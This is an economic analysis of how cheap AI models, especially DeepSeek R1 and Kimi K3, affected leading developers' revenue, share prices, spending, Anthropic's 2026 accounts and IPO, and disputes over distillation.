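Reliability is one reason for customers to pay more for a model. Suppose an expensive model costs $2 a task and fails 5 per cent of the time, while a cheap one costs $0.40 and fails 10 per cent of the time. If each failure takes $50 of an employee's time to correct, the average cost per task is $4.50 with the expensive model and $5.40 with the cheap one. The cheap model is cheaper overall only if a failure costs less than $32 to correct.

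Switching also costs companies money. A company that uses a coding agent has connected it to its software, set its permissions, and tuned its instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, and would have to redo some of this work for another model. Individuals who switch would lose their chat history and the personalisation based on it. A cheap model alone may not replace a coding agent or an office assistant, because the model is only one part of the product.

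Most companies concentrate their use on one model even when they have access to several. Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025, just over half of companies in Microsoft's Azure data used only one model in a given month, down from more than three quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several still used one of them for more than 90 per cent of their work.

Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier that they can hold legally responsible for errors and data leaks. Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make anyone responsible for these. Chinese developers face an additional difficulty because Chinese law requires them to cooperate with state intelligence. An American company can host a Chinese model without sending any data to China, but Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believe foreign agents could intercept their queries even then. Developers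 of closed models may lose customers who stay because of that belief once those customers learn more about how open models work.

A developer that sells a cheap model may be unable to serve everyone who wants it. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. K3 was also slow, generating 33 tokens a second compared with 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent hosts can add capacity only if they have enough suitable chips.

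### Customers who switch or divide their work

These obstacles matter less when the savings are large. Taboga cites reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Many other customers use a cheap model for simple tasks and keep an expensive one for difficult tasks.

How much revenue the developer of an expensive model loses to a cheaper one depends on which tasks the customer was paying for. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on 10,000 tasks, 8,000 of them easy, and a cheaper model can do the easy ones for a tenth of the price.

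| | Spending on easy tasks before | Spending on hard tasks | Company's new bill | Expensive developer's loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task costs $1 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $2,800 | 80% |
| Easy tasks cost $0.25 and hard ones $4 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $8,200 | 20% |

In both cases the expensive model loses four fifths of the tasks. But if the hard tasks are much longer, its developer keeps most of the revenue. This helps explain how developers of closed models could lose so much of OpenRouter's token traffic and still earn a large share of the revenue.

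As in Taylor's calculation, the developer may then have less money for research but just as much reason to improve its best model, as long as the improvements help with difficult work.

### Harvest, defend or dominate

An established developer can also try to make its customers less likely to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice in a two-period economic model. In the first period, an incumbent developer sells access to its AI model to a company that builds an application with it. In the second, a new developer offers a competing AI model, and the application company decides whether to switch.

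The incumbent chooses its fee and how open to be with its model's weights, documentation and tools. More openness makes the model easier to adapt, which encourages use in the first period. But the application company can later reuse some of the published material to adapt the competing model.

As the application company works with the incumbent's model, it learns how the model behaves and can adapt it more cheaply in future. This experience is of little use with other models, so the company has a reason to stay with the incumbent. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning effect is.

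| Strategy | Strength of learning | Fee in the first period | Openness | Customer's choice in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Switches to the new developer |
| Defend | Moderate | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strong | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

Suppose harvesting would earn the incumbent $10 million in the first period and nothing in the second. Defending would lead to less use at first because the model is harder to adapt, but it would still be better if it earned $7 million in the first period and $5 million in the second. With stronger learning, a low fee might reduce first-period revenue to $5 million but raise second-period revenue to $9 million by encouraging the customer to gain more experience with the model.

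A price cut can therefore be an investment in keeping customers, even if it reduces profit at first. OpenRouter's promotion is limited evidence that this can work. About 32 per cent of the customers who used Luna or Terra during the promotion used one of them again in the six days after it ended, and 18 per cent used them at least as much as before. Six days is too short to show whether those customers would stay if a better or cheaper rival appeared.

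Xu and colleagues also find that requiring full openness can backfire. An incumbent that would have charged a low fee to keep an application company as a customer may conclude that the company will leave anyway, and so raise its fee while it can. The company may then invest less in adapting the model, even though adaptation has become easier. This harm can disappear if the company can apply its experience to another model.

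Experience that carries over from one model to another also makes it harder for the incumbent to keep customers by any of these methods. Customers who can change models easily may still have to revise their instructions and repeat their tests. If software starts doing this work for them, a developer will gain less from attracting customers early with low prices, and a cheaper rival can win them over more quickly.

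## What happened to profits, spending and the number of developers

If cheap models slow the development of more powerful AI, we would expect investors to value the leading developers less, those developers to have less money for new models, and some of them to stop training new models. We can check each prediction against share prices, accounts and spending plans since January 2025. It is much harder to establish what would have happened without cheap models than what happened as they spread.

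### How share prices moved after R1 and K3

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. For R1 he measured the change from Friday 24 to Monday 27 January 2025, because investors took several days to react. For K3 he used 15 to 17 July 2026, because they reacted almost immediately.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
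| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The two falls in the S&P 500 were the same size, but different companies lost the most. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about costs. If DeepSeek could train and run such a model so cheaply, developers might need far fewer chips than expected, which was bad for Nvidia. K3 came with no such claim and cost nearly as much to use as the leading American models. He interprets the July falls as a response to the arrival of another credible supplier with similar prices.

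The new supplier mattered most to companies whose main business was selling similar models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 was released, and MiniMax had the only open model that accepted images and video directly. Tencent and Alibaba also publish good open models, but they have large businesses in other fields. Alibaba's shares fell by only 0.7 per cent, and shares in Xiaomi, a phone maker with its own AI models, rose by 3.9 per cent.

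None of these figures measures the effect of a model release. Companies were reporting earnings on both occasions, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. This other news may have enlarged the falls or hidden part of them, so Taboga doesn't treat the falls even as upper limits on the effect. He also had to choose which days to count. Comparing companies over the same few days removes some of the problem of other news, since the fighting can hardly explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Tencent lost about 1 per cent, but news about Zhipu alone still could.

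The slowing claim depends mostly on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had listed shares at the time. Traders could use contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges to bet on their future share prices. After K3, the contracts fell by 5.0 per cent for OpenAI and 1.8 per cent for Anthropic, but they are thinly traded, so their prices may be unreliable. Taken at face value, a 5 per cent fall means a developer must sell 5.3 per cent of itself to raise what 5 per cent would have raised before. Zhipu would have had to issue 54 per cent more shares to raise the same amount. On this evidence, K3 raised the cost of funding mainly for other developers of cheap models.

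### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The first quarter's computing costs and operating result were calculated by subtraction.

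| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, when K3 was released and a price war followed. Cheap rivals account for only a small part of this slowdown, although it looks like what the slowing claim predicts. Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. With the same use and no cuts, revenue would have grown by 52 per cent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models,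 data retention rules that put some customers off Fable, and strong competition from OpenAI's expensive GPT-6 Astra.

The return to an operating loss also had other causes. Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, bought at higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It also recorded about $2 billion for matching charitable donations, which used no cash. The price cuts cost it about $600 million, less than an eighth of what it spent on the short-term capacity. That revenue would have been just enough to avoid the loss, but the urgent purchase of more capacity suggests that Anthropic had plenty of uses for it.

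Later quarters will show more of the effect, because the cheaper Opus 5.5 went on sale only eight days before the third quarter ended and Anthropic didn't cut Fable's list price until November.

Anthropic's computing costs cover both running models for customers and developing new ones, so Sacra warns against calculating a gross margin from them. They still give a rough lower limit. If all the computing had been used to serve customers, Anthropic would have kept 52 per cent of its revenue after paying for it in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third. Before the accounts became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 per cent. That now looks too low, unless Anthropic has other large costs of serving customers, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

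The same figures allow a guess at how much computing went to research. If the gross margin was 60 per cent in the third quarter and computing was the only cost of serving customers, their requests would have used $6.8 billion of the $9.9 billion, leaving $3.1 billion for research and other purposes. At a margin of 70 per cent, $4.8 billion would have been left. Each ten points of margin is therefore worth about $1.7 billion a quarter, which Anthropic could lose if cheap rivals forced it to cut prices faster than its costs fell.

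Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period a year earlier. The company still reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but most of the loss came from investors valuing the company more highly, which raised the value of notes they could exchange for shares by about $94 billion.

Some people close to Anthropic worried about cheaper rivals. An early investor told Axios in June that companies were noticing how much they spent on Claude. The same article, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), quotes the head of the appliance company Mill calling the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Sacra gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.5 and so has an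 alternative to Claude. Anthropic's five largest customers provide a quarter of its revenue, so losing one could hurt. Yet existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much in September as a year before, so the new work they gave Claude far outweighed any they moved to cheaper models.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

By November, Anthropic had agreed to buy or lease computing capacity worth $895.4 billion. Parekh put the total in the October filing at about $800 billion, and Tully's figure of $630 billion probably leaves out $161 billion of leases on systems that use Google's chips. The November total includes agreements that Anthropic signed after September, so the company was still adding to its commitments while it cut its prices.

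Some of this money may never be spent. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing, notes that about $213.8 billion either depends on conditions, such as partners finding finance and regulators giving approval, or comes with a right to withdraw before the agreement starts. Some partners intend to borrow the money for the data centres. If lenders become more cautious, Anthropic may get the capacity late, get less of it or pay more.

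About half of the total, $447.5 billion, is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year starting in October 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to an annual rate of $68 billion. The company therefore has to keep growing to meet the later payments, and a cheap rival could make that harder even without taking any of its existing customers.

### How the share sale went

Anthropic completed its share sale on 20 November. It priced the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. The sale covered 1.127 billion shares, including some sold by existing shareholders and all the extra shares that its banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

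The two sales raised about $119.5 billion, 24 times what OpenAI spent on the four months of research before GPT-5. About $91.6 billion of the public sale's proceeds went to Anthropic and the rest went to existing shareholders, according to *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026), a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Including the partners' money, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees. It already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, for a total of roughly $250 billion, more than three times what its computing contracts require it to pay in the first year.

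The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, well above the $965 billion valuation at which it had raised money in May, before K3, but below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed earlier in the autumn. Anthropic sold about 7.8 per cent of itself for $117.6 billion. At a $2 trillion valuation, it would have needed to sell 5.9 per cent to raise the same amount.

Cheap models may explain part of that difference, but investors had several other reasons for caution. Oreskovic mentions a change of leadership at Nvidia and public opposition to data centres, while 吕 points to falling technology shares, more expensive finance for AI infrastructure and doubts about how soon the spending will pay off. Even if cheap rivals caused the whole $500 billion difference, the existing owners lost about 2 per cent of the company as a result, and Anthropic still got the money.

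### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI's finances are harder to follow because it hasn't yet sold shares to the public. In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion, based on what customers were paying at the time. Sacra estimates Anthropic's share at $65 billion, which would leave OpenAI with about $35 billion, roughly twice its rate in late 2025.

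According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI missed important revenue targets early in 2026, after losing tens of billions of dollars in 2025, and still expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By November it was reportedly trying to raise $20 billion instead of $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion.

OpenAI's results fit the slowing claim better than anything in Anthropic's accounts. OpenAI cut its prices deeply, fell short of its revenue targets and then lowered its fundraising target by a third, to $20 billion. But the order of events doesn't fit, because OpenAI missed its revenue targets before it made its largest price cuts in July. A low valuation also isn't limiting how much it raises, since its existing owners would give up only 1.6 per cent of the company for the $20 billion. The $10 billion reduction matters for one year's research budget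 but is less than 2 per cent of the computing plan.

Developers of cheap models depend on investors even more. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Zhipu took in about 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and spent about 1.6 billion on research, more than eight times as much. MiniMax took in about $53 million in the first nine months of that year and spent about $180 million on research. Both have grown since, but companies in this position cannot fund their next model from sales. If K3 permanently lowered their share prices, it reduced their research funding far more directly than Anthropic's.

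Moonshot AI itself had no such trouble. Soon after releasing K3, it was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion for a Hong Kong listing. That is about 100 times its annual revenue of $300 million, compared with the roughly 19 times Sacra's estimate of annual revenue at which investors valued Anthropic in November. Investors are evidently willing to finance a company that releases its model weights for free, at least while they expect it to grow quickly.

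### Capital spending and chip sales

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 because they expected developers to need fewer chips were wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue was about $39 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January, the day before most of the fall in its share price. It rose to $44 billion in the next quarter and $82 billion in that same quarter a year later.

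The largest buyers also spent more than they had planned. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta announced their 2025 capital spending plans in the 17 days after R1's release, when their managers could take DeepSeek's costs into account.

| | Plan for 2025, announced after R1 | Spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Amazon | About $100 billion | $131 billion | About $220 billion |
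| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | Up to $145 billion |

Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion in 2026, which brought the four companies' planned total to about $740 billion, according to figures that Fortune published in October. That was 80 per cent more than the roughly $410 billion they had spent in 2025. Cheap and capable models were available throughout this period and didn't stop the growth.

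Cheap models may still have reduced investment. If the four companies would have planned to spend $820 billion in 2026 without them, then cheap models lowered planned investment by about a tenth, even though it still rose by 80 per cent. Detecting an effect of that size would require knowing within a few per cent what the companies would otherwise have spent. Even the companies' own forecasts can miss by more than that. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about 24 per cent more in 2025 than they had planned with only eleven months of the year left.

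Taboga sees Nvidia's growing sales as an example of the Jevons paradox, with cheaper tokens increasing demand for chips. Cheaper tokens may have contributed, but they probably don't explain a doubling of Nvidia's sales on their own, because measured price elasticities are close to 1. Models also became able to do longer and more valuable work, and developers bought chips to train new ones.

Capital spending is an imperfect measure of competition among AI developers, because cloud companies also build data centres to run other developers' cheap models, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

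None of the large developers or cloud companies appears to have cut its spending plans and named cheap models as the reason. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases on some American data centres, and some commentators blamed DeepSeek. Microsoft replied that it still intended to spend more than $80 billion that financial year, and it did.

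OpenAI has changed its plans more than the others. In November 2025, Sam Altman put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, compared with the $600 billion by 2030 that Tom's Hardware reports. The two figures cover different periods, so the real reduction may be much smaller. OpenAI also gave up most of its plans to own data centres and now relies on leasing them. Tom's Hardware links OpenAI's difficulties to weak revenue and large losses, and expects the July 2026 price cuts to make them worse. This is a journalist's prediction about margins, and OpenAI has not said that cheap rivals made it build less.

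A company might not admit this even if it were true, because doing so would frighten investors. The lack of any such admission is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one, because a company that had cancelled tens of billions of dollars of planned construction would have had to explain why.

### Developers that stopped

Several developers did give up training large general-purpose models. The best-known cases date from 2024 and early 2025.

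| Developer | When | What it did instead | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | March 2024 | Sold AI systems to businesses | It no longer wanted to compete on next-generation models |
| Adept | June 2024 | Worked on AI agents for businesses | Training its own models would have required too much fundraising |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Adapted other developers' models for its chatbots | Many more trained models had become available, and training had become too expensive |
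| 01.AI | January 2025 | Built smaller models and business software | Only the largest companies could afford the largest models |
| Baichuan | Spring 2025 | Concentrated on medicine | It had spread its efforts too widely |

The three American companies stopped five months or more before R1 appeared. They gave cost as the main reason, and costs were rising. In Amodei's stylised example, training a model costs ten times as much each year, so a start-up that could pay for one generation would soon be unable to pay for the next. Adept described exactly this problem in its statement and didn't mention cheap rivals.

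Character.AI gave both reasons. When it started, a company that wanted a chatbot with a distinctive personality had to train the underlying model itself. By 2024, such a company could use someone else's model, including free ones such as Meta's Llama, and spend its money on adapting it. Character.AI's interim chief executive later told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive for even a very large start-up.

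The two causes can be separated in principle. Suppose a company expects its own model to bring in $600 million if there is no good alternative, but only $200 million more than it could earn by adapting a free model if one exists. If training costs $100 million, the company will train its own model in either case. If training costs $400 million, it will stop only if the free model exists. If training costs $1 billion, it will stop even without a free model. Inflection and Adept would probably have stopped even without free models. Free models may have been the deciding factor for Character.AI in early 2024, but training costs may later have risen enough to make it stop regardless.

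In China, the timing more strongly suggests that cheap rivals pushed developers out of frontier training. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, moved some of its training staff to a joint laboratory with Alibaba in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3, a cheap base model, and shortly before it released R1, which was built on V3. Lee said that start-ups couldn't afford to keep building ever larger models. Within two months, his company was selling business software that ran on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan, led by the search-engine entrepreneur Wang Xiaochuan, also narrowed its ambitions, and in August 2025 it released a medical model built on Alibaba's open Qwen. Both companies might have run out of money for frontier training anyway, but free models gave them something to sell after they stopped.

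These cases fit the prediction that fierce competition discourages developers that are behind while the leaders carry on. They are weak evidence that competition slows progress at the frontier, because none of the five was in the lead when it stopped. Some of their research also continued. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders, and Google rehired the two engineers who had founded Character.AI. All three companies also paid to license the start-ups' technology. The number of independent developers fell, but many of the people went on doing similar work with much larger budgets.

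No frontier developer has stopped developing models since cheap models became good. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released more capable models in the four months after K3, and Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba each published stronger open models in the year after R1. So the number of developers close to the frontier has grown, even though several weaker ones have dropped out.

### Releases brought forward

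Altman gave the clearest statement that a cheap model had made a rival hurry. On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell, he praised R1 for what it could do at its price, called having a new competitor invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He added that he believed computing power was more important than ever, unlike the investors who were selling chip shares.

It is less clear that OpenAI did hurry. Four days later it released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, as planned. In December it had scheduled the release for around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman had said the model was a couple of weeks away. Many people still took it for the answer to R1. In April Altman announced that GPT-5, the company's next flagship, would come a few months later than planned, and that OpenAI would release the reasoning model o3 separately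 in the meantime. GPT-5 came out in August.

R1 had a more visible effect on what OpenAI gave away. At the end of January 2025, Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source and needed a different strategy. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight reasoning models small enough to run on modest hardware. The models were a response to DeepSeek but did not advance the frontier.

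American developers responded faster to K3. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash within about a week, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 soon after. Opus 5 overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis' index and sold at the same price as the model it replaced. Tom's Hardware presents both releases as attempts to compete with Chinese models.

Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so neither company could have developed one in that time, and K3 could at most have changed the release dates. Taboga mentions a theory that American developers hold back finished models and release one whenever a rival catches up. He finds that the order of events fits the theory but knows of no public evidence for it. If it is true, a cheap rival brings capabilities to customers sooner without making the developer any better at producing them, and a developer that releases its finished models early has fewer left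 for the next time a rival catches up. The timing of both releases also fits the simpler explanation of coincidence, since companies that release a new model every few months will often release one soon after a competitor does.

OpenAI's release dates in 2026 don't suggest a change of pace after K3. It released GPT-5.4 in March, then GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 on 9 July, a week before K3. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI therefore released two new versions in the four months before K3 and two in the four months after. Counting versions is a crude measure of pace, because each developer decides how large an improvement deserves a new version number, and a company could be spending much more effort on each version.

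If releases speed up in 2027, cheap models will be only one possible cause. In its amended filing, Anthropic added a warning that AI may soon double the speed of AI progress. It defines this as making as much progress in one year as developers made in two between 2018 and 2024, and says it hasn't yet found any model to have that effect. Mowshowitz describes having AI improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to hurry even if every rival charged as much as it does.

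## How cheap models help others to enter and catch up

The number of developers close to the frontier grew after DeepSeek released R1, even though several weaker ones gave up training large models. Cheap models may have helped. A newcomer can build on weights that someone else has published, copy published methods, train on a better model's answers, or have cheap models do part of the research. Each of these saves part of the cost of developing a model, but the newcomer still has to pay the rest.

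### Building on published weights

Developers first pretrain a large model to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach the base model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. DeepSeek says the base model accounted for 95 per cent of the $5.9 million it spent on computing for R1. A company that starts from a published base model avoids the cost of training one.

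The company still has to pay researchers, collect examples of the work it wants the model to do, and run experiments that may fail. If it sells a service, it also needs the ingredients Taboga lists besides the weights, including a search system for information such as current prices or new laws, because the weights contain nothing about events after training ended. Even adapting a large model is expensive. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and retraining all the weights takes several times as much memory.

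Cursor avoided the cost of pretraining by building its coding agent on a Kimi model, but it now depends on Moonshot AI or someone else to publish a better base model when this one falls behind. Published weights therefore help companies enter the market for AI products much more than they help them compete to build the most powerful model. Similarly, a state with a suitable data centre can run K3 without anyone's permission, but it would need far more chips, data and researchers to train K3's successor.

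### Learning from published methods

Lambert describes how one idea moved from academic research into frontier-scale models. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a way for a model to keep track of a long text with less computation. By mid-2026, Moonshot was using its own version in its K3 model, and Alibaba had switched its Qwen models to a related design.

Moonshot says K3's new design, together with better data and training methods, made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing into capability. At that rate, a result that once took $100 million of computing now takes $40 million. A rival that copies the published part of the design doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it, including the failed ones, but still has to pay for its own training run. It also needs good data, which developers often keep to themselves, though Nvidia has published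 the training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models.

Lambert thinks followers also save money by pursuing approaches that others have already shown to work, while the leading American developers pay to explore new ones. He considers this a likely reason Moonshot got so close to them with far less capital. Moonshot also had few customers until recently, so it could use more of its chips for training. A follower loses the savings from pursuing proven approaches once it catches up and has to find the next one itself. Mowshowitz expects the change from following to leading to be difficult and expensive for Chinese developers.

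The leaders can read the same papers, so published methods may speed up the frontier as much as they help anyone reach it.

### Training on a better model's answers

In distillation, a strong model can provide answers for a weaker model to imitate, grade the weaker model's work, or write practice tasks for it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, but they object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

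Collecting a model's answers to train another model costs little compared with developing the first one. At $25 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 4.8, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $800,000, plus the charge for input. The developer also needs a base model good enough to learn from the answers and the computing to train it. The benefits are uneven, but they can be very large for a skill that the developer has no good way of training on its own, according to Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects.

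The best model available is usually the most useful one to distill from, and it tends to be expensive and closed. But newcomers can still benefit from it through cheap models that were distilled from it. If a newcomer builds on open weights that another developer trained partly on Claude's answers, the newcomer benefits from Claude without using it.

### Using cheap models for research work

Much of the work of building a model is sorting, correcting and rewriting data, and a cheap model can do a lot of it. At list prices, using a model to read 100 billion tokens of text and write a cleaned version of the same length would cost $6 million with Claude Fable 5 and $42,000 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, a model it released in July 2026.

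The developer still has to pay for the training run and check the cheap model's output. If that model gets 2 per cent of 10 million examples wrong, the training data will contain 200,000 errors.

Models can also do some of the engineering. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI used Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent, and that Moonshot had K3 design a chip for running a very small model. The established developers have better models for this work and more chips to run them on. AI labour may therefore help a small team build a model it otherwise could not, while helping the leaders even more.

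### Cheap closed models and open weights

Newcomers can learn more from an open model than from a closed one of the same quality and price, though both put similar pressure on rivals' prices. Anyone who downloads the open model can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, which makes it a better teacher for distillation. The developer of a closed model may forbid customers from using even the model's answers to train a competing model.

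A developer can also withdraw a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models because officials feared that foreign military intelligence might use them. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Neither Moonshot nor any government could disable the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

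A developer that publishes its models' weights can stop with its next model. Alibaba used to offer its largest models only through its cloud service, then announced in July that it would publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, companies that had built on its open models could keep using them but would fall further behind with each closed generation.

### The distillation dispute

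Anthropic has made the most detailed public accusations. In February 2026, it said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to copy Claude's skill at programming, using tools and working as an agent. In June, Freifeld reported on a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* lists Anthropic's figures for five of them.

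| Date of accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
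| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu AI | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ in length and Alibaba's two overlap, so the figures can't be added up or used to rank the companies.

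Anthropic says it identified the developers from technical records of the requests, and that other companies saw some of the same activity. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations more credible, but outsiders cannot check the records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that Alibaba trained three generations of Qwen on Claude's written reasoning, and used Claude to help develop its training systems and study new model designs.

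The US government has supported the accusations. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

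In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but didn't say it had ordered them.

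The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to The Next Web. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on such data.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on their behalf in July, saying that the accusations lack evidence and amount to a double standard because many American companies distil Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September, it called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Even if everyone distils, much of what Anthropic alleges could still be true. The remaining disagreement is about whether these companies did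 it covertly and without permission, and how much it helped them.

### How much imitation explains

The number of exchanges does not show how much they improved a model. Anthropic says its own experiments with distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these developers collected. That makes a substantial effect plausible, but the result depends on the student model and what it could already do.

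Lambert thinks distillation from American models contributed relatively little to K3, if anything. He attributes K3's quality mainly to work on the same problems of data, design and training that American developers face. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter a Chinese rival, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Mowshowitz is convinced that Moonshot distilled Claude, but thinks this is far from the whole explanation. He says K3's enormous size is one reason for many of its gains, and notes that its estimated score on a broad index of capabilities is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 therefore needs no special explanation, although distillation may have contributed to that trend.

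Taboga gives a technical reason to doubt that imitation is enough. A model that has only copied a teacher learns what to do in the situations the teacher encountered, so a mistake of its own can lead it into a situation for which it has no example. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

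For example, a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of going off course at each step will do so in about 5 per cent of 10-step tasks, 34 per cent of 83-step tasks and 92 per cent of 500-step tasks. K3 took an average of 83 rounds on Artificial Analysis' long office assignments. A developer can reduce this problem with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and is rewarded for succeeding, so it practises recovering from its own mistakes. Only Claude Fable 5 beat K3 on the office assignments, which would be surprising if Moonshot had done little more than copy answers.

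Taboga's argument applies to copying answers, but Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. A model trained on its own attempts, with a better model grading them, can learn to recover from its mistakes. Distillation could therefore help with long tasks too, though the developer would still have to pay for the training.

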